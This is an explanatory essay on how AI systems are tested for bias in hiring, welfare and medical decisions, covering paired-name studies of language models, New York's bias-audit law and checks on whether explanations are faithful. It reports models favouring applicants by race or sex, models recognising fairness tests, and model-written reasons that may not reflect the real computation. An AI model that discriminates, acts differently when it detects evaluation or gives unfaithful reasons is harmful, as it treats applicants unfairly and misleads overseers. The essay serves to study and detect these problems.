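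The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), from 2021, tests a model with questions that have a known unbiased answer. For example, a question might describe a landlord interviewing a Nigerian and a Swede, then ask which of them had fallen behind with the rent. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Another version supplies the missing facts, so a model cannot get full marks by always declining to choose. Testers can also measure how often the wrong answers match a stereotype. If a model wrongly names someone in 100 unanswerable questions and picks the stereotyped person 80 times, that suggests bias, because random guesses would split about evenly between the two people.

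Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from deciding on an application, though. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models that passed explicit bias tests still showed stereotyped preferences when they compared two candidates.

Open-ended replies have no single correct answer to check against, so testers count features such as politeness or sentiment. Keita and colleagues asked five models, mostly older ones, to write short recommendations for matched applicants. The researchers had added words like "empathetic" to the women's résumés and "decisive" to the men's. The recommendations used more adjectives of warmth for women and more adjectives of agency for men. The difference shrank sharply when the researchers excluded the added words from the count, so the models were largely repeating words from the résumés.

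### Paired applications

Most experiments on language models borrow a design from labour economists, who send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan applied this design to 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They built 24,024 pairs of applications for 6,006 real US job postings, giving one applicant in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered yes or no when asked whether an applicant should get a phone screen.

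Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. If b pairs favour the White name, c favour the Black name, and N is the number of pairs, the gap is (b − c) / N. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. The test statistic is about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A field experiment with 108 large US employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

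Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training changed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and did not test different training methods.

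The gap can also hide many inconsistent decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but its gap was only 3 points. By the formula, about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. Most of these differences cancelled out in the gap, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

Tests with matched applications can give a different result when the model estimates a salary. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models estimated average salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for women. This doesn't necessarily contradict the preference for women that Gao and colleagues found, since a system could select more women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them.

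### Realistic details can bring a gap back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that show little bias with a simple hiring prompt still show little with a more realistic one. They gave models real IT résumés with different names and an instruction not to discriminate. With the simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

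GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given details about Meta and answered only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 to 11 points. When gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

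The effects were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company that tested only one of these prompts could conclude that its system was biased or unbiased, depending on which prompt it used.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so the preference alone could have another cause. But the researchers also used other data to locate the parts of the models' internal calculations that tracked race and sex. Neutralising those parts shrank the gap, which is fairly good evidence that race was involved.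 *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of résumés without identifying details, rightly warns that inferring someone's background from a résumé does not by itself prove any effect on hiring.

Newer models may be less biased, or researchers may be testing them in easier conditions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the estimated racial gap in shortlisting was −0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2).

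To check that the method could detect bias, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered a large one almost exactly (0.48 for a planted 0.50) but could not reliably detect the smallest, so they could have missed small biases. Their prompts were also minimal, so the results do not show whether these models would stay even-handed if the prompts included the company details that Karvonen and Marks added.

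### Why results change with the test

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers signal a user's identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal shifted the answers. Shifts from the same type of signal were almost the same for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98, while shifts from different signals for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage.

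A signal of identity can also carry other information. In a separate test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the names, honorifics and pronouns independently of the descriptive words. Male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, while male names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Someone who saw only the combined result might have attributed all of it to the applicant's sex.

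Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing the patient's sex altered 10% of that agent's actions, most of those changes could be noise. A tester should therefore rerun the unchanged prompt first to measure how much the answers vary.

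Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies was significant after correction. The differences between configurations were much bigger. One configuration gave the White male reference patient the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses, and another gave the same patient that dose in 93%. The evidence was weaker for opioids than for pain ratings because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 points between patients.

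Models can often tell that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran sometimes asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with ties allowed. The models tied them every time, and when asked later what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They may have tied the applications because they were equally good, rather than to hide a preference, since they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

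The researchers avoided this problem by varying the quality of the applications and rotating the names, so that no single prompt looked like a test. The models then stopped ranking candidates as tied and mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time, but still showed no detectable racial preference. They favoured whoever was listed first by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect in the rankings.

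Even careful testers make mistakes with matched cases. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. But the Black names had appeared on different, weaker applications. When the same applications were compared, the effect of the rewording was only 0.01 points.

### From laboratory tests to deployed products

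System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, give employers and cities limited help. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two bias evaluations, one for political even-handedness and the other BBQ. In its later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the models generally perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points that the company considers most important about the launch's safety, which cover matters such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and monitoring but not unequal treatment of demographic groups.

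In 2025 OpenAI used 500 prompts to test GPT-5 for political bias, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. The results matter to people who ask a chatbot about politics, but a model that discusses parties even-handedly can still favor applicants with certain names.

A developer would struggle to test a general-purpose model for every use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting a fixed pass mark, such as the four-fifths rule, for models whose future uses are unknown. It recommends evaluating them under different designs and inputs and disclosing information that later users will need. This approach seems sensible, but it leaves much of the testing to the companies that build products with the models and the organisations that use them.

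Those organisations should test the decision they make. A clinician who reviewed the medical cases in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, rejected three of its labels because triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away. The test had asked for a yes-or-no decision, which triage does not involve. Karvonen and Marks's more realistic prompts also mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) points out that most fairness datasets reflect Western contexts, so test materials may also fit the local population poorly.

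Cost is another obstacle. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which proposes automating paired tests of recruitment software, notes that building dozens of matched résumés for each type of job is expensive. Repeating the tests every time a company retrains its model does not fit a normal release schedule.

Suppose the imagined city adds a language model that summarises claimants' letters for the official. To test it usefully, a tester would run matched letters with a range of names and writing styles through the city's own prompt and model version, several times each. The tester would then give the summaries to officials without revealing which were pairs, and compare the decisions as well as the wording. Both comparisons are needed because calling one claimant "confused" and another "mistaken" may not affect the official's decision, or it may determine which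 claimant has to wait three weeks for their money.

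## What can a passed fairness test miss?

A fairness test depends on many assumptions, including that the model predicts the right thing and that the data cover everyone it affects. If either assumption is wrong, a system can pass and still treat people unfairly. A system can also pass because someone chose a test that it would pass.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to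 qualify.

The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, which its maker treated as a measure of need. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and lower trust in the health system.

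A tester who checked the scores against costs would have found them well calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify. Under the four-fifths rule, White patients would have appeared to be the disadvantaged group.

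The researchers found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare the scores with patients' actual health. To measure the size of the bias, they ran a simulation that repeatedly swapped a healthier White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally sick. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

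A real model would probably do less well than the simulation, which used health outcomes that nobody knows in advance. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. Changing only the target still nearly doubled their share. The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients, and an experimental version that predicted a mix of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

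Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the case to argue that an audit can lend technical authority to an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to ask who chose the target and what alternatives they considered. (They also credit the whole rise to 46.5% to a better target, which overstates what the new targets achieved.)

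The imagined city could make the same mistake. Suppose its training data label a claim as containing an error whenever an official corrected it, including when the claimant had asked for too little. If 150 of the model's 600 true positives are claims for too little, the city's fairness test counts them as successes in every rate, even though the city has stopped paying 150 people to whom it owes more money.

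### Testing one step of a longer process

Small gaps can compound over several stages. If women pass each of three hiring stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women get through all three at only 73% of the men's rate (0.9³).

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process by which Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an agency analyst turns it into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draws up a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The employer interviews those candidates and makes the final choice. The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

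Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
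| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appeared in the data. They may never have registered, the analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the records. Comparing the groups in a dataset cannot reveal a problem for a group that isn't in it.

The gaps in shortlisting deserve attention, but the evidence for them is weaker than the sample size suggests. The data do not cover candidates' skills or experience. The significance tests treat every entry as independent, although the same candidate can appear in many entries. Men's rates in the three salary bands are all below their overall rate of 11.89%, so the bands must leave out many entries. The finding of overall parity is also shaky, because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes from employers after sending them a shortlist.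 Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, an auditing firm, and so has an interest in the paper's call for continuous evaluation.

Nobody could tell whether the disparities came from the pool of candidates, the software or the analysts. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditors how it matches and ranks candidates, or share any fairness tests of its own. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The agency could start recording its own searches immediately, but it would need rights in its contract to get the information TalentClue did not share. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every public purchase should guarantee access to documentation and independent testing.

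Even full access to the software would not be enough to determine whether a ranking is fair. Fabris (2025) ran an experiment and interviewed recruiters, and concluded that fairness also depends on the screen on which recruiters see the ranking and how they work through the list.

### New York's bias audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to "automated employment decision tools", which score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

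The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median and calculates the impact ratio from those shares.

A ratio based on the median score can fail to reflect what happens to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, then 14% of men and 6% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.43.

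The law sets no pass mark, and an employer with a terrible result may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The required audit does not cover age or disability. The duties fall on employers, not on the companies that build the software. The notice must tell candidates that they can ask for another selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

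The employer also decides whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such tool, or use one in a way that falls outside the definition. It might have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look, or emailed its notices to candidates. It might also have kept an audit private because the result was bad, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues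 call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. Galdón-Clavell describes the 391 as "covered" employers, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of them were.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools to avoid this problem.

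### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

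That 53% can be consistent with the earlier work by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because the 53% is a share of audits rather than of ratios. The 13 separate reports in the earlier study contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports would contain at least one that did (1 − 0.96³⁰). The percentage of audits with a low ratio therefore depends heavily on how many groups the auditor compares.

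The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem than the ratios. The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so passing that audit doesn't show that the hiring tool is fair. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

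Most reports used real data, but auditors may combine records from many employers and jobs. Pooling hid gaps in the pymetrics records, and in these audits it also makes it hard to tell whose hiring a report describes. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies that used the same vendor's tools. An employer can comply using an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for.

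Some people still drew sweeping conclusions from these documents. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm said tools had "passed" when most applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm with a "failed" result.

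### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The 17 are unproven, and one company may account for several of them, but the difference is too large to put down to judgement calls. The paper also reports that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

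Enforcement depended on complaints, but many would not have arrived. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department because operators misdirected them. Rejected applicants would also seldom know that a tool had been involved, let alone whether the law covered it.

DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to train staff, route complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic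 decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division.

Columbia News Service reported that the city had brought no enforcement action under Local Law 144 by September 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none when they published in mid-2025. It is unclear whether the tougher approach has since led to a penalty under this law. The City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

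### People whose group nobody recorded

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Several audits lacked this information for more than half of the applicants. The law requires the auditor to state how many applicants have missing information, but the auditor leaves them out of the rates.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose an employer knows of n women who applied and selected s of them, and another x applicants are of unknown sex. If all x are women, their true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

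s / (n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if the employer rejected all of the unknown applicants, and the upper limit if it selected them all. If the employer selected 40 of 100 women and 50 people are of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40 / 150 to 90 / 150, or 27% to 60%. Suppose it also selected 50 of 100 men. The published ratio is 0.8, which just passes. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

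The employer could narrow the women's range, because it knows how many of the 50 it selected. Suppose it selected 20 and rejected 30.

| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 selected are men, the 30 rejected are women | 40 / 130 = 31% | 70 / 120 = 58% | 0.53 |
| The 20 selected are women, the 30 rejected are men | 60 / 120 = 50% | 50 / 130 = 38% | 1.30 |

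The women's rate now lies between 31% and 50%. But moving people out of one group moves them into the other, so the range for the ratio is no narrower, and the employer still can't tell which sex its tool favours.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied their formula to the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the researchers say the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, but that assumption may also be wrong. In the Barcelona data, 24% of records didn't include gender, and Galdón-Clavell suggests that some non-binary candidates may have withheld it for fear of discrimination. If the people who expect bad treatment are the ones who don't answer, the remaining data will make the system look better than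 it is.

### Ways to fill in the missing data

One common response is to infer the missing attribute. US lenders and regulators, for instance, have estimated race from surnames and neighbourhoods. If the imagined city had no record of birthplace, it could guess from claimants' names. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of foreign-born people and 90% of native-born people, and the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets flagged. Among the 9,000 correct claims in the city's earlier fairness test, the tester would see this:

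| | Labelled foreign-born | Labelled native-born |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 2,160 | 6,840 |
| Flagged | 317 | 583 |
| False positive rate | 14.7% | 8.5% |

The true rates are 18% and 8%. Random mistakes mix the two groups together, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 6.

Mistakes that aren't random can instead exaggerate the gap. Suppose the method never mislabels a native-born person but misses 360 foreign-born people with local-sounding names, whom the model flags only 8% of the time. The measured rates would be 20.5% and 8%, a gap of 12.5 points. The tester should check the guesses against a sample of people whose birthplace is known, and compare the errors for flagged and unflagged claims.

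Guessing also creates sensitive records about people without their consent. The city could avoid this by asking a trusted third party, such as the national statistics office, which may already have claimants' birthplaces on record. The city would send the office a list of claimants with their flags, and the office would send back only the number of people in each group, so city officials would not learn where any particular claimant was born.

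The weak point is matching the two sets of records. People who move often, or whose names have several spellings, are hard to match, and the city's model may flag those same people. If, among foreign-born claimants with correct claims, the office matched 90% of those not flagged but only 60% of those flagged, it would calculate a false positive rate of 12.8% instead of 18%. The office should report how many flagged and unflagged claims it failed to match. It may also have to withhold very small counts to protect privacy, so the results could leave out the smallest groups.

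The most direct solution is to ask people, if the law allows it. Data protection law in Europe restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, though the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. Even where asking is legal, claimants may not want to tell a city that investigates them where they or their parents come from. A voluntary survey whose answers the officials never see would probably get more replies than a question on the claim form. The tester could then compare how often the model flags people who replied and people who didn't. If it flags the second group more often, the survey is missing people who matter to the result.

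None of these methods recovers everyone, so the tester should publish the range as well as the best estimate. A best estimate of 0.8 is weak evidence of a pass if the true ratio could be 0.53.

### Choosing a test that the system will pass

Gerchick and colleagues point to the danger of "discrimination-hacking" in audits, in which the auditor selects the data or the model that gives the most flattering result. This is similar to "p-hacking", in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that worked.

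An employer can turn a failure into a pass without falsifying any data, just by choosing which quarter to report. Suppose a tool's long-run selection rates are 50% for men and 39% for women, a true ratio of 0.78. With 400 applicants of each sex per quarter, the measured ratio would reach the passing mark of 0.8 by chance in roughly 38% of quarters. An employer that can pick the best of four quarters has about an 85% chance of finding one that passes (1 − 0.62⁴).

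Local Law 144 leaves room for employers to publish only favorable results, since an auditor may be able to choose the period and whether to pool jobs. Some reports gave results for several pass marks, which is more informative, but nothing stops an employer from trying several in private. There is no proof that any New York employer did so, but the employer pays the auditor and no outsider sees unpublished results. One remedy is to write down the groups, measures, dates and thresholds before anyone looks at the data, and to file that plan with a regulator.

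### When the results go out of date

The result of an honest test can also become outdated. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Lower rates leave less room for a gap, so the drop in the overall rate explains part of the improvement.

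With roughly equal numbers of women and men, the published figures imply that the ratio rose from about 0.69 in 2017 to 0.87 in 2022. If it had stayed at 0.69, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.3 points. So the gap seems to have narrowed partly because women's relative position improved, and not only because shortlists became harder to get onto. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the model or trying to close the gap, and the cause of the improvement remains unknown.

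Either year's result would have misled someone who relied on it in the other year. A yearly audit helps only if it uses new data, but some of the 2024 audits in New York appeared to cover the same period as those from 2023. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers also posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one and made trends harder to see.

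The imagined city could recalculate its false positive rates every month, but with only 150 foreign-born claimants with correct claims each month, the rate for that group would vary a lot by chance. If the true rate were 18%, a single month could easily show anything from 12% to 24%. A rolling six-month rate would be steadier, but it would take longer to show a real change.

### Thin guidance and borrowed standards

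Even well-meaning testers don't always know how to calculate a fairness measure. The impact ratio is one of the simplest, yet 54% of the New York audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate of any group, as the law requires. Auditors had interpreted the instructions differently, generally over which groups could count as having the highest rate. The law lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and a very small group may well have the highest rate.

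Gerchick and colleagues also discuss interviews and public comments, studied by Groves and colleagues, in which auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. The auditors also worried that the law's vagueness would let less scrupulous firms pick whatever interpretation suited them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard reporting format and a public archive, which would help with this but would not settle how an auditor should treat a ratio of 0.79.

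The usual standards also reflect where they came from. Galdón-Clavell applied the 0.8 threshold in Barcelona but noted that neither EU nor Spanish law contains such a number. New York's audits use the racial categories of a US federal reporting form. In the Barcelona data, which record country of origin instead, 10.3% of Spanish candidates were shortlisted, compared with 5.8% of candidates from elsewhere in the EU. An auditor who used either set of categories in India would miss discrimination by caste.

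Some critics argue that the measures themselves reflect one culture's values. Equal selection rates suit a society that sees jobs and benefits as things individuals compete for, and fairness as even treatment between groups. People who believe that officials should first help the neediest households, or those supporting large families, might consider equal rates irrelevant.

This argument is stronger against the choice of measure than against measurement itself. A false positive rate of 18% for one group and 8% for another means the same extra weeks without money in any culture. Local values affect which groups are compared, which harm is counted and how large a gap is tolerated. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the people affected to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it, and those people could also have a say in its tests. If the imagined city agreed the groups and measures with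 claimants' organisations in advance, it would also be harder for the city to switch to a more flattering test later.

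## How is an explanation checked against the model it explains?

A fairness test can show that a model flags foreign-born claimants too often without showing why it flagged any one of them. Any reasons that officials and claimants receive come from an explanation, which may be wrong. Checking the explanation is difficult because usually nobody knows exactly why a complex model gave a claim a particular score. Testers therefore use the explanation to make a prediction, for instance that the score will fall if a certain input changes, and run the model to see whether the prediction is correct.

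People cannot check an explanation just by looking at it. Suppose the official's screen gives the claimant's month of birth as the main reason for a flag. Either the explanation is wrong or the model does use month of birth. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, that people cannot reliably tell which. A sensible-looking reason can do more damage, because it may lead people to trust a flawed model.

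### Four kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to read. Suppose the imagined city's model used only three inputs:

score = 0.06 + 0.04 × addresses in three years + 0.05 × months of irregular income + 0.03 × monthly rent in hundreds of euros

A claimant with four addresses, five months of irregular income and a rent of €800 scores 0.06 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.71. The formula is its own explanation and can mislead only if someone summarises it badly. Other models only appear readable. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites several studies that criticised "attention" weights, a built-in feature of many neural networks, as unfaithful explanations.

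For models that nobody can read, researchers often use feature attributions. LIME makes many altered copies of a claim, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. SHAP compares the claim with a reference, such as an average claimant. It switches the inputs from the reference's values to the claim's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages over all possible orders. (In practice it often takes a sample, since a dozen inputs have 479 million orders.)

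Attributions for neural networks often use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. In the three-input model, the gradients are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03. Gradients depend on the inputs' units, so rent would look 100 times less important if the city recorded it in single euros instead of hundreds.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "we would not have flagged you if you had had one address". The tester can check it by running the model once with that change. This example is true because the score with one address is 0.59, below the city's threshold of 0.6. The same statement about two addresses would be false, since the score would be 0.63. But a true counterfactual may not help the person much, because it gives only one of several changes that would have worked, and that change may be impossible to make, such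 as undoing a house move.

Language models can write down reasons for their answers. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but nothing guarantees that the written reasons match the calculation that produced the answer.

### A deletion test by hand

A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. If the explanation is faithful, the fall should be large. But a model with three inputs cannot run on two, so the tester has to replace each removed value, usually with zero or an average. For example, if the average claimant has had one address and one month of irregular income, and pays €700 in rent, a tester using averages would replace a removed rent figure with €700.

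| Input | This claim | Fall in score if set to zero | Fall in score if set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Months of irregular income | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Rent | €800 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The official's screen lists addresses and income as the two reasons for the flag. Suppose another explanation method lists income and rent. The tester removes each pair of reasons in turn and checks which removal produces the lower score.

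| Reasons removed | Score with zeros | Score with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and income | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Income and rent | 0.22 | 0.48 |

The other method does better when inputs are replaced with zeros, and the official's screen does better when they are replaced with averages, although the model, the claim and the explanations are the same. With zeros, replacing the screen's two reasons lowers the score by 0.41, slightly less than the average of 0.43 for two inputs picked at random. With averages, it lowers the score by 0.32, compared with 0.23 for random inputs.

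Averages seem the better choice here, because nobody has had zero addresses and the official wants to know why this claim stands out from others. But averages, like random values, can describe people who could not exist. A tester should therefore try more than one set of replacement values and report each set with its result.

The tester can also reverse the test by keeping the named inputs and replacing everything else. If the tester keeps addresses and income and sets the rent to the average, the score is still 0.68, so those two inputs are enough to cause a flag. If the tester keeps income and rent instead, the score drops to 0.59 and the flag disappears.

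### Removing inputs and retraining

Removing an input may lower the model's score because the altered case, such as one with zero addresses, looks like nothing in the training data, even if the input didn't matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a model that classifies photographs. The model was right 76.68% of the time on intact images, but only 0.5% of the time when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new model trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar look of the damaged images rather than the loss of information.

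Hooker and colleagues proposed an alternative called remove and retrain. The tester ranks the pixels of every image with an explanation method, replaces the top-ranked share in both the training and test images, trains new models from scratch, and measures their accuracy. Accuracy should fall more with a good ranking than with a random one. The basic methods they tried, including plain gradients, did no better than random. Two methods that combined attributions from many noisy copies of each image did far better.

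The researchers also tried the method on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so this ranking would have scored well on a deletion test. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

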